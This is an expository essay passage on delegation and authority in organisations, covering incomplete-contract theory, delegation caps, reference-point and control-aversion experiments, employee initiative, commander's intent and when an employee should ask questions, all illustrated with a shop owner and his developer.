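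Dubnick and Justice (2014) report in *Barnard's Regret* that, nearly two decades after his book, Barnard came to believe that moral responsibility and accountability might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority does. They develop this idea in a direction he might have taken, replacing self-interested indifference with "ethical acceptance", in which people follow the organisation's needs because of commitments they hold. They also suggest that leaders should pay attention to how their organisations arrange accountability and discretion.

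This would change what puts an order inside the developer's zone. She could keep packing parcels without question, because nobody is likely to ask her to justify it. She would stop before exporting the customer list, even though it takes two minutes and she loses nothing by it, because she would have to answer to the customers.

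## Incomplete contracts: who decides what was left open

Neither the developer's employment contract nor the statement of work from her freelance days specifies who may receive the shop's customer list. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every circumstance, and by that standard almost all contracts are. Since the 1980s they have studied who gets to decide what the contract left open, and what the parties lose if the wrong person decides.

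### Why the gaps stay

Contracts are incomplete partly because people can't foresee everything, and partly because writing down even what they do foresee takes time. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, add that before the work starts, the parties would have to describe how each decision should depend on a great many possible events. Once they know what has happened, only a few details matter, and they can settle those easily. Planning for every way the site might fail at Christmas could take weeks, but if the payment page fails that morning, one phone call is enough to decide what to do.

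The remaining reason contracts are left incomplete is that sometimes both parties know a fact but can't prove it in court. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) uses the example of a wedding caterer. A judge can find out whether the caterer served food, but not whether the cake was good or the host was friendly to the staff. Similarly, the owner might promise the developer $200 extra for code that the next developer can easily read. If he later denied that the code was readable, she would have trouble proving him wrong. The promise is therefore worth little to her, so they leave it out.

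Economic models usually treat a clause as either free to enforce or impossible to enforce. Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, call this division artificial. If a contract pays a $200 bonus for readable code, an expert witness could probably tell a court whether the code was readable, but nobody would pay an expert $3,000 to settle a dispute over the bonus. On a contract worth millions, the same clause might be worth having.

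### The owner of the asset decides

Grossman and Hart divide the rights in a contract into two kinds. Specific rights are those that the parties list. Residual control rights cover every decision they didn't list, and these belong to whoever owns the asset in question. Suppose a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't mention a second print run. The owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

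This gives the shop a rough default rule. The website and the customer list belong to the owner, so he decides anything about them that the contract leaves open. The developer owns her laptop and the reusable code she brought with her, so she decides whether to use that code for another client. The rule fits less well when someone has access to something she doesn't own. Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control, but the developer's administrator account lets her change the owner's database.

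Ownership matters even though the parties can always strike a new bargain. In Grossman and Hart's account, a worthwhile second print run will happen whoever owns the press, because the publisher can pay the printer to do it. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, so he can demand a larger share of the profit. A publisher who expects this will put less effort into promoting the book in the first place.

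Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. Learning a special cuisine would cost him 100. His meals would then be worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anyone else. Nobody can write a long-term contract about this, so the bargaining happens after the chef has learned the cuisine, and he and everyone whose agreement he needs split the 240 equally.

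If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's agreement and the tycoon's. The chef expects a third of 240, which is 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the two of them can easily replace the skipper. The chef then expects half, which is 120, and learns the cuisine. He would also learn it if he owned the yacht himself.

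Now suppose the skipper can study the history of the local islands, also at a cost of 100, and so add another 240 to the value of the trip.

| Owner of the yacht | Chef's share of his 240 | Does the chef learn? | Skipper's share of his 240 | Does the skipper study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 80 | No | 120 | Yes |
| Chef | 120 | Yes | 80 | No |
| Tycoon | 120 | Yes | 120 | Yes |

The tycoon should own the yacht, even though he learns nothing and makes no effort, because both of the others need his agreement anyway. If one of them owned it, the other would have to bargain with one more person.

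In this version of the theory, an owner's only right is to keep other people away from the asset, but that is enough to give him influence over the people who work with it. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer who dislikes one of a contractor's workers can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers therefore have a reason to please whoever controls the assets they need, which is a further answer to Alchian and Demsetz. Under this theory, the word "employee" also matters less than it seems to. Grossman and Hart point out that an insurance salesman who owns his client list is in a different position from one whose company owns it. If the company owned the list and everything else he used, they add, he would be in the same position as an employee.

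Giving one side control has a drawback, because the other side loses it. If the shop owner bought the developer's business and put her on a salary, he could interfere in how she runs it. He might promise to interfere only when it helped, but he couldn't write that promise down, since residual rights cover the decisions that nobody managed to list. If she expected him to interfere, she might stop improving her collection of code. Grossman and Hart use this drawback to explain why one enormous firm doesn't own everything.

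### Having the right and having the knowledge

The person with the right to make a decision often doesn't control it. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. The shop owner has formal authority over which database the site runs on. But he knows nothing about databases, and if he trusts the developer to want roughly what he wants, he will approve whatever she recommends. She then has real authority, which he can take back by learning enough to judge for himself or by overruling her blindly. Both have drawbacks. If he often overrules her, she has less reason to research the options, because he may not use her work. Giving her formal authority as well would encourage her to research more, but he could no longer stop a choice that suited her and not the shop.

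### How much freedom to grant

Hart and Holmstrom trace problems of this kind to information that only one side has, though there would be little to study if agents adopted their principals' aims. They distinguish two cases. In the first, the principal can't see what the agent does. In the second, the principal can see what the agent does but not the circumstances that would justify it. Holmström's delegation problem is of the second kind. The principal can't check the circumstances and doesn't vary the agent's pay with the agent's choice, so the principal can only decide which choices to allow.

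Suppose the developer rents server capacity for the shop each month. The best amount to spend depends on how many customers are about to visit, and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Only the developer can work out that amount. But she gets the complaints when pages are slow, so she always wants to spend $200 more than is best for the shop.

Let s be the best amount for the owner and a the amount she spends, both in thousands of dollars. Every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and she prefers to spend s + 0.2. The owner's loss is the square of the error, (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples his loss.

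If he gives her full freedom, she overspends by 0.2 every month, and the loss is always 0.2² = 0.04.

If he orders her to spend 0.5 whatever happens, her taste for extra capacity no longer affects the outcome, but he also loses the benefit of her knowledge. The best amount may be as much as 0.5 higher or lower. For a number drawn evenly from a range of width w, the average squared distance from the midpoint is w²/12. The width here is 1, so the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is twice the loss from letting her do as she likes.

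A third possibility is to let her choose freely up to a cap, c. She hits the cap whenever she would like to spend more than c, which happens when s is above c − 0.2. In those months the best amount lies anywhere between c − 0.2 and 1. Since she will spend the same amount in all of them, the owner wants it to be the amount that fits them best on average, which is the midpoint:

c = [(c − 0.2) + 1] / 2

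Solving this gives c = 0.8, a limit of $800. (Moving the cap slightly also changes which months it affects. But in a month right at the edge she would have spent the capped amount anyway, so this makes no difference to the answer.)

With that cap, she spends as she likes in the 60% of months when s is below 0.6, at a loss of 0.04 each time. In the other 40% she spends 0.8, while the best amount lies evenly between 0.6 and 1. The average loss is:

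0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × (0.4² / 12) = 0.024 + 0.005 ≈ 0.029

The cap therefore cuts the loss from full freedom by about a quarter. It does some harm in the busiest months, when the shop needs $1,000 of capacity and gets $800. The owner accepts this because the cap also stops her from spending $900 or $1,000 in months when $700 or $800 would do.

By the same reasoning, the best cap for any bias b up to one half is 1 − b, which gives an average loss of b² − 4b³/3.

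| Amount by which she overspends | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed order | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

An agent whose wishes are close to the principal's should get nearly complete freedom. The cap falls as their wishes diverge. When the gap reaches 0.5, the developer would hit the cap every month, so the owner might as well give her a fixed order.

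More elaborate rules don't help here. Suppose the owner allowed any amount up to $800 except between $400 and $600, hoping to push her down to $400. When she wanted $450 she would spend $400, but when she wanted $550 she would spend $600. In the months affected, the average loss would rise from 0.040 to 0.043.

This partly explains why spending limits are so common. People spending an employer's money usually err by spending too much, on a better hotel or a faster server, and a limit restricts only overspending. The employer can enforce it by checking one number on a receipt, without understanding why the agent spent the money. Most decisions fall below the limit and need no review. The allowance in the shop's change procedure for changes that take under half an hour works in much the same way, but limits time instead of money.

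A limit can also be too tight. If the owner overestimated the developer's bias and set the cap at $600, the average loss would be 0.04, the same as with no cap. In practice he can reduce this loss by letting her ask for more in a busy month, an option the model doesn't include.

### What each side feels entitled to

Hart and Moore came to doubt that people accept limits as calmly as the developer in the delegation problem, or bargain with as little bad feeling as the chef and skipper. By 2008 they thought that they and others had overemphasized investments like the chef's cooking lessons. They also saw that if people always bargain their way to the best available outcome, it is hard to explain why authority or delegation should matter.

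Hart and Moore's 2008 paper starts by distinguishing the letter of a contract from its spirit. A court can enforce the letter, which for the developer means a login that passes the agreed tests. It can't make her write readable code or answer a quick question on a Saturday. Hart and Moore assume that doing the job properly is about as easy for her as doing the minimum, so which she does depends on whether she feels well treated. She feels well treated if she gets what she thinks the contract entitles her to. When the contract allows several outcomes, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best, but not to anything better than the contract allows.

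A party who gets less holds back some of the effort or goodwill that no court could enforce. Hart and Moore call this shading. Buyers can do it too, for instance by quibbling over details or paying late. In the model, a party imposes a loss of θ dollars on the other for each dollar of disappointment, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer, costs the seller nothing to supply, and the two have left the price open. The buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. If they settle on p, he is disappointed by p and she by 100 − p. After shading, they end up with:

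Buyer: 100 − p − θ(100 − p) = (1 − θ)(100 − p)

Seller: p − θp = (1 − θ)p

Together they get (1 − θ) × 100. If θ is 0.3, they lose 30 at any price, because a higher price reduces the seller's grievance by as much as it increases the buyer's. If they had fixed the price when they signed, neither would have hoped for a better one, and they would have lost nothing.

A fixed price may turn out to be unacceptable to one side. Hart and Moore give an example with three possible situations, which differ in what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller.

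| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost to the seller | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The seller would refuse a fixed price of 9 in situation 2, and the buyer would refuse a fixed price of 10 in situation 1. If the contract allows any price from 9 to 10, they can trade in all three situations, but in situation 3 they will disagree over where in that range to set the price. If θ is 0.5 and the three situations are equally likely, the average total gain is 9.7 with a price of 9, 10 with a price of 10 and 12.8 with the range, so the benefit of flexibility far outweighs the resentment it causes. If situation 3 arises 98% of the time and the others 1% each, either fixed price yields 19.7 and the range only 19.3.

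Their theory gives another reason for the employment contract Simon modelled. Employer and employee have directly opposed interests in the wage, so they fix it. They often care much less about which task comes next, so they can leave that to the employer without much resentment.

Hart and Moore use competition to explain why a low price should cause no resentment if the parties agree on it at the start, but would if they settled on it later. Six months before a wedding, the family can approach many caterers and a caterer can find many weddings, so both sides can see what the market will bear. A week before, they are stuck with each other, and a price settled then looks like one person's choice. Hart and Moore admitted that these assumptions were strong and that no existing experiment supported them precisely.

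### Fixed and flexible prices in the laboratory

Hart then helped run an experiment. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) had students in Zurich trade as buyers and sellers for 15 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers. Each buyer could buy one unit and each seller could supply two, so sellers had to compete.

Each buyer first chose a type of contract. Under a rigid contract, an auction between the two sellers fixed the price. Under a flexible contract, the auction fixed only the lowest permissible price, and the buyer later chose a price between that minimum and 140. Then both sides learned the seller's costs, which were 20 with 80% probability and 80 otherwise. Rigid prices were always too low to cover the higher cost, so when a rigid contract met that cost, no trade took place and each side received 10.

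Finally, the seller chose the quality. A unit of normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer and one of low quality only 100. Low quality also cost the seller 5 more to produce, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers were like that, buyers should always have chosen flexible contracts. They could have paid the same low price as under a rigid contract when costs were low, and still traded when costs were high.

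| | Rigid contract, low cost | Flexible contract, low cost | Flexible contract, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 40.7 | 51.1 | 98.4 |
| Sellers who chose normal quality | 94% | 75% | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 78.9 | 29.7 |
| Seller's average profit | 20.4 | 29.8 | 16.9 |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more than sellers with rigid ones, but they still sabotaged the product about four times as often when costs were low. Buyers with flexible contracts had to pay at least 75 to get the quality that buyers with rigid contracts got for about 40. This is hard to explain by a simple dislike of unequal outcomes, because outcomes were more unequal under rigid contracts. It makes sense if sellers compared the price with what the buyer could have paid.

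Across both cost levels, buyers averaged 77.9 with rigid contracts and 68.9 with flexible ones. They chose rigid contracts half the time overall, and the share rose from 38% in the first round to 56% in the last. Fehr and colleagues ran this version with five separate groups, and buyers did better with rigid contracts in all five.

Sellers, however, did worse with rigid contracts, averaging 18.1 compared with 27.2 under flexible ones. The two sides' averages add up to 96.0 for rigid contracts and 96.1 for flexible ones, so rigidity mostly moved money from sellers to buyers. The buyers' advantage also depends on numbers the researchers chose. They acknowledge that flexible contracts could have been better for buyers too if high costs had been more frequent or sabotage less harmful.

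The individual choices fit the theory reasonably well. Of the 68 sellers, 24 supplied low quality only under flexible contracts and 27 never did. Those 27 also fit the standard view that people don't pay to hurt others. Seven more came close to the predicted pattern, and ten clearly departed from it.

One variation makes the explanation more convincing. The researchers lowered the maximum price from 140 to 95, which was just enough to allow trade when costs were high. Buyers then had no choice of price in those cases, and sellers delivered normal quality 95% of the time, up from 70%, even though they received slightly less. When costs were low, buyers paid less than before (46.8 on average) and still got normal quality more often (81%). Sellers seem to have stopped hoping for prices they could no longer get.

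In the other variation, a random draw replaced the auction, using prices from the original experiment. The rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%. Rigid contracts were no longer clearly more profitable for buyers, who chose them only 28% of the time. As Hart and Moore had predicted, people accepted a low fixed price more readily when it came from competition.

The experiment suggests that if the shop owner promises the developer "a bonus of up to $500" and pays $100, he may get worse work than if he had promised $100 at the start. But the students traded anonymously and met new partners each round, so the result may not apply to an owner and developer who know each other and have to keep working together.

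### When a minimum backfires

In that experiment, sellers reacted badly to freedom that buyers had kept for themselves. People can also react badly when a principal takes freedom away from them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested this with a game in which the agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The principal first chooses whether to leave the agent free or insist on a minimum transfer. The agent then decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives two points for each. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the pair.

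A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one is imposed, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose a minimum. The agents' average contributions were quite different from what selfish agents would give.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
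| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing the lowest minimum, 5, halved the average contribution. The least generous agents had to give a little more, but many who would otherwise have given far more than 5 cut back. The highest minimum, 20, raised the average because it forced more out of the selfish agents than the others held back. Most agents who gave less under control said they took it as a sign of distrust. Many principals seem to have expected this reaction, since only about a quarter imposed the minimum of 5, while nearly half imposed 20.

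Later work has narrowed the finding. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the game four times with the two lower minimums. They mostly found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to leave principals significantly worse off for imposing control. In experiments where the two sides could first agree informally, a minimum both had accepted often did no harm. The drop in effort also disappeared when the binding minimum applied to the principal as well as the agent.

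Limits don't always insult people, then, so principals need not avoid them altogether. A low minimum that one side imposes on the other is close to the worst case, since it prevents little and still signals distrust. The $800 cap on server spending prevents a real but modest loss, and an owner who announced the cap as a reprimand could easily lose more in goodwill than he saved. He would probably do better to agree on the cap when he hires her and keep to it himself.

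### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that the agent knows what would be best for the principal, so the parties may disagree about whose interests should prevail but not about what the principal's interests are. In the delegation problem, the developer knows the exact amount needed and then adds $200 for her own comfort. In both of Hart and Moore's theories, and in Grossman and Hart's, the parties share all the relevant information by the time they have to decide. In the standard model that Hart and Holmstrom describe, the principal and the agent agree from the start on what each result is worth to the principal.

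A developer with no bias could still rent too much capacity because she overestimates how much the owner cares about fast pages. A cap would limit her worst errors but wouldn't correct that misunderstanding. Suppose, too, that the shop's accountant asks her for the customer list to finish a tax return due in three hours, and the owner isn't answering his phone. The list is his, so he holds the residual right to decide. She therefore knows whose wishes count, but she still has to work out whether he would want her to send it.

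## How employees infer what is wanted, take initiative and decide when to ask

The developer can't ask the owner about the customer list, but she has some idea of what he would say. The accountant has worked for the shop for years, but the owner once complained when a supplier got hold of some customers' addresses. People who act for others often have to rely on cues like these. Common ones are the price, the deadline, who is asking, earlier jobs, the custom of the trade, what the principal checks and his stated purpose. The developer had all of these cues when she repaired the login as a freelancer.

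### Price and deadline

The developer could infer from the $800 price that the owner wanted a repair. If he had set aside $8,000, she might have asked whether he wanted a whole new login system. This reasoning works only if the owner knows roughly what such work costs, and shop owners often don't.

Developers find it hard to disregard a client's estimate of how long a task will take, even when they have good reason to. In one experiment, software professionals estimated the hours a task would take. Some heard nothing about the client's expectations, while the rest learned what the client expected and were told to ignore it.

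| Client's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None given | 160 hours |
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

Four hours was absurdly short for this task, yet it lowered the estimates even more than 40 hours did. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. In a similar experiment, professionals said the client's figure had influenced them little or not at all. Anchoring can be expensive. A Norwegian public agency announced a budget of €25 million for a software project and received bids close to that amount. The project cost about €80 million, and the agency eventually cancelled it.

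The way a client asks about cost can also change the estimate. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, asked 54 people at a web-development company to estimate the same project. Half estimated the total effort directly, with a median of 220 hours. The others first said how much the company could finish in 30 hours, then estimated the rest, for a median total of 85 hours. In a second experiment the medians were 200 and 120 hours, but individual estimates varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The shop owner should probably ask "What would this cost?" rather than "How much can you do for $800?"

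Deadlines have similar effects. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a field experiment in which Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Misleading information affected these companies less than it affected people in laboratory studies. The strongest effect came from a requirement to finish within three weeks of starting. It lowered the estimates, even though a rushed project tends to take more hours in total because it needs more people and they have to coordinate.

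A distant deadline can mislead people in the opposite direction. Zhu, Bagchi and Hock (2019) found in *Mere Deadline Effect* that people take a longer deadline as a sign that a goal is harder to reach, even when the extra time is incidental. If the owner had written "by the end of next month" only because he was going on holiday, the developer might have suspected a deeper fault than he had in mind. She might also have filled the extra weeks with work. *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future*, a book chapter on estimating time, cites Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available.

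### Who is asking, and what they usually want

If a shop assistant reports the login error, the developer can start looking for the fault, but she shouldn't assume the assistant can approve an $800 repair. The requester's knowledge matters too. A fellow programmer who asks her to "fix the login" may care how she does it, while the owner mainly wants customers to get in.

People also misjudge how urgently others want something. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don’t Need to Answer Right Away!*, asked public-sector employees in Spain to recall non-urgent emails they had either received or sent outside working hours. On a scale from 1 to 7, receivers rated the sender's desire for an immediate reply at 3.64 on average, while senders rated their own at 2.63. The gap appeared across eight experiments with 4,004 participants, and in one experiment it also appeared for urgent emails. It shrank when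 the sender added a short note saying the message could wait. If the owner emails about the login at 11 p.m., he may not want a reply that night.

Earlier jobs are often better evidence, because the developer has seen how this client reacted. If he thanked her last time for a plain repair and a short note, she can plan the same again. But a recent job can also distort her sense of scale. In one experiment, the median estimate for the same medium-sized task was 195 hours among software professionals who had just estimated a large task and 95 hours among those who had just estimated a small one. A developer who has just finished a six-month rebuild could easily treat the login job as bigger than it is.

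When a client has no history to go on, employees can infer some of what is wanted from the customs of their trade. Herbold and colleagues found that bug fixes in Java projects customarily include tests but few general improvements.

The developer can also notice what the owner checks. If he always tries new pages on his phone, she should make sure that the login works well there. But things he doesn't check may matter to him too. A principal checks what he can see and understand, and he often hires someone because he can't judge the rest. One software team fell two weeks behind on work for a product launch but still delivered every feature on time and on budget by cutting back on testing, which the client was unlikely to notice. Luckily, only minor failures followed.

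The stated purpose is usually the most useful cue, because the developer can apply it to problems that neither the developer nor the owner foresaw. It can also conflict with the other cues. Suppose the owner mentions on Wednesday that a sale starts on Saturday and that he expects ten times the usual number of customers. This is a reason to test the login under heavy traffic, which would take four hours and cost $400. But the $800 price and the Friday deadline suggest he wants something simpler.

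She should consider how each cue arose. He probably agreed to $800 without thinking about traffic, so the price is poor evidence that he doesn't care about it, though it is good evidence of what he has agreed to pay. She should therefore tell him about the risk and the $400, and let him choose. If she split the difference and did two hours of testing, he would pay for a test that might not find the problem.

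### What counts as part of the job

Employees also have to decide which tasks belong to their job. Researchers use the term "extra-role behaviour" for useful work that a job doesn't formally require. One much-studied form is organisational citizenship behaviour, which includes helping a colleague who has fallen behind.

*Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Morrison, 1994) surveyed 317 clerical workers and found that they disagreed about which of these activities were part of their jobs. The differences were related to their commitment and to social cues at work. Workers were also more likely to do something if they considered it part of the job. A later meta-analysis, cited in Wang's doctoral thesis, found the same tendency. An employee who helps every new colleague may therefore see this as part of her job rather than as generosity. Cause could also run the other way,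 since someone who has helped for years may come to see it as her job.

Perry (2013), citing Morrison, reports that supervisors tend to define a job more broadly than their subordinates do. A study of 431 supervisor-subordinate pairs found the same difference. The subordinates all held the same job at one company, in branches in the United States, Australia, Japan and Hong Kong. Participants in Japan and Hong Kong were also more likely than those in the United States to see some kinds of citizenship behaviour as an expected part of the job.

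This disagreement can cause resentment even when everyone behaves well. Suppose the developer, now on a salary, spends an hour teaching a new shop assistant to use the order system. She sees this as a favour to the owner, but he thinks it's part of her job, so he doesn't thank her. Next time she may leave the assistant to work it out alone.

Even when the developer's job is broad, her permission may be narrower. The owner may expect her to help everyone in the shop but not want her to change how they work. Moon points out that much of the research on citizenship behaviour has concentrated on helping. In *Taking charge at work*, Morrison and Phelps (1999) studied a bolder behaviour they called taking charge, in which an employee voluntarily tries to improve how people do the work. The developer would be taking charge if she saw the packers copying addresses by hand and introduced a program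 that printed the labels.

Morrison and Phelps collected reports from 275 white-collar employees in different organisations and from their co-workers. The co-workers' reports help because people may exaggerate their own initiative. Employees took charge more when they felt responsible for bringing about change, were confident in their abilities and thought that top management was open to suggestions. These are correlations, so they can't show that open management leads employees to take initiative. Employees whose earlier suggestions succeeded may also have come to see top management as open.

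### Credit and resentment

Managers don't always welcome such efforts. In 2009 the organisational psychologists Adam Grant, Sharon Parker and Catherine Collins reported two field studies, one of managers and one of firefighters, in which supervisors were more likely to reward initiative with a good performance rating when the employee expressed concern for others or showed little negative emotion. Supervisors seem to judge the motive along with the act. The owner may admire the developer if she introduces the label program cheerfully and says it will spare the packers' wrists, but he may take it as an attack if she complains about how badly he runs the shop while introducing it.

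A later study, *Bridge building within the province of proactivity* (2012), examined whether proactive supervisors value initiative more than passive ones do. Taking charge did not lower employees' ratings, but employees who failed to take charge received lower ratings if their supervisors were proactive. Fuller, Marler and colleagues (2015) similarly proposed, in *Leader reactions to follower proactive behavior*, that leaders reward initiative when they feel responsible for constructive change themselves. A habit that one manager sees as a strength can therefore irritate the next, or the reverse.

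Performance ratings show whether the boss was pleased, but the results of the work matter too. The label program might annoy an owner who likes the old method even though it saves the packers five hours a week, or it might please him and then misprint every foreign address.

The form of the initiative probably matters too. *Being proactive at work* (Belschak and Den Hartog, 2010) describes a secretary who prepares a file for her boss's meeting before he asks, and a customer service employee who suggests a cheaper administrative procedure. The boss can turn down the file or the suggestion, just as the shop owner can turn down a proposed extra, so this kind of help is a safe start for an employee who doesn't yet know her boss's tastes.

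### Working to rule

Employees sometimes work to rule, which means they follow every written rule and do nothing beyond their contracts. This shows how much they normally do that isn't required. If the developer worked to rule, she would stop answering the packers' questions about the order system, because her contract mentions only the website, and she would wait for written approval before correcting a misspelt product name. The shop would be in trouble within a week, even though she had followed every instruction.

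The political scientist James Scott described how Paris taxi drivers used the tactic in disputes over fares and regulations. They obeyed the whole traffic code to the letter, and traffic in the city came to a halt. This worked only because the city normally depended on drivers to bend some of the rules sensibly. Withdrawing effort that isn't required is a threat because the work depends on that effort.

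An ordinary literal-minded employee would cause less disruption than workers in a dispute, who choose the most obstructive reading of each rule and often also refuse overtime. In 1972 the English Court of Appeal held that railway workers working to rule were breaking their contracts, because they were applying the rule book in order to disrupt the railway. On that view, even an employee who follows her instructions to the letter must interpret them reasonably.

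### Commander's intent

Armies need subordinates to go beyond the letter of an order, but they also need to keep them coordinated. One solution is commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should be at the end. The commander also sets limits, and the subordinates choose the method. This is a central part of mission command, an approach the German army developed in the nineteenth century after Napoleon's campaigns had exposed the weakness of rigid drill and blind obedience. The US Army added commander's intent to its doctrine in 1982.

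The shop owner might write, "Customers must be able to buy from us when the sale starts on Saturday. Don't touch the order records, don't spend more than $50, and don't take the site offline during the day." Suppose the developer discovers on Friday that she can't repair the login in time. If she had only been told to "fix the login error", she would have no basis for choosing an alternative. But from the owner's statement of intent, she can tell that she could switch on the shop software's guest checkout, which lets people buy without logging in, and finish the repair next week.

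The purpose has to be neither too narrow nor too broad. "Make sure the login works" would not cover guest checkout, while "increase our sales" might seem to cover a 30% discount. The limits matter too, because the developer can't tell from the purpose alone what the owner would refuse to risk.

This way of working requires the commander to trust subordinates' judgement, and subordinates to trust that he will support them if they act in good faith and things go wrong. If the owner shouts at the developer for switching on guest checkout, the developer will wait for instructions next time. German commanders also relied on knowing each subordinate personally to decide how much freedom to give him. Both sides need enough training to use words in the same way. If two officers understand "delay the enemy" differently, the one who receives the order may confidently do the wrong thing.

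In the 1990s, four US Army battalions took part in a test of how well commanders convey their intent. Each battalion commander issued orders to four company commanders. Everyone then considered two unexpected situations. In the first, the company couldn't carry out its assigned task but could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the second, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders said what they would expect them to do.

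The battalion commanders judged that the decisions matched their intent in 17 of the 32 cases, or 53%. Three of those matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. In another three of the 17, the decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander thought his subordinate's approach was broadly right. Without these six, the figure falls to 11 cases, or 34%. Company commanders who got it wrong generally hadn't referred to the statement of intent. Some stuck to their original task even when events elsewhere threatened the whole operation, and others refused to act without more information.

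Only 16 company commanders took part, so the percentages are rough. The result is still sobering, because these were professional soldiers and each had a written statement with enough information to decide. Serving together longer didn't obviously help, although time together ranged from one week to 21 months.

Commanders can make their intent harder to understand by writing too much. The 97 intent statements in one review ran from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander's long statement mostly told each unit how to do its job. When a subordinate asked what he really wanted, the commander explained in a few sentences what had to go right and why, which was arguably much clearer.

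Too little control causes different problems. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders an objective and a route and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. The brigades coordinated so poorly that one watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted the lack of firm control.

Practice seems to help. In one training method, a commander and a subordinate separately explain on video how they would respond to the same scenario, then watch the recordings together. Two hours of a related exercise improved shared interpretation among 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The shop owner and the developer could do a simpler version in ten minutes, ideally before his long flight, by asking each other what she should do if the repair fails on Friday night or if she finishes on Wednesday. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*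 argues that commanders have a greater responsibility to issue clear orders when communications are more likely to fail.

### When a question is worth its cost

If the owner is within reach, the developer can simply ask. But each question takes time, so she needs some way to decide which ones are worth asking. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, is greater than the cost of the question. If p is the chance of a wrong guess, L is what it would cost and q is the cost of asking, she should ask when:

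p × L > q

Suppose a question takes five minutes of her and the owner's time combined, and she thinks each guess has a 10% chance of being wrong. She has to decide whether to send password-reset links by email or text message, and building the wrong version would waste three hours. She also has to word the message that customers see when they mistype a password. If the owner dislikes it, she can change it in 20 minutes.

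| Decision | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost | Cost of asking | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or text message | 180 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| Wording of the message | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Act, then report |

If an employee has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking a five-minute question saves time on average when the mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. If the mistake would waste three hours, asking saves time even when she is 97% sure.

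In the second case, as with the email plan, reporting makes the mistake easy to correct, because the owner can object before he copies the wording into a printed guide for customers.

The calculation assumes that the owner's answer removes the risk of error. In general, the value of a question is the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the time the error would waste. If his answer would only cut the chance from 10% to 5%, asking about the reset links is worth nine minutes, which is still enough to justify the question. If he knows no more than she does about which kind of database to use, asking him is worth nothing, however much time a mistake would waste. She can often improve her odds by asking about his business instead. He may have no opinion on databases, but he can tell her that he plans to open three more shops.

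She will probably underestimate both p and L. People are overconfident about how well they understand each other. Giurge and Bohns cite research in which email readers thought they had recognised sarcasm more reliably than they had. People are also overconfident in their forecasts. *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future* describes students who gave a minimum and maximum time for programming tasks. The actual time should have fallen inside their range in 98% of cases, but it did so in only 57%.

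The cost of a mistake is easy to underestimate because a few mistakes are far more expensive than the rest. The same chapter describes a project with 443 tasks. More of them took less time than predicted (215) than took more (196), yet the project as a whole overran by 15%, because the overruns were larger. Suppose bad wording usually takes 20 minutes to fix, but one time in ten it also breaks the site's foreign-language pages and costs ten hours. The average cost is then:

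0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 78 minutes

At a 10% chance of error, the expected cost is 7.8 minutes, so she should ask after all.

### What the rule leaves out

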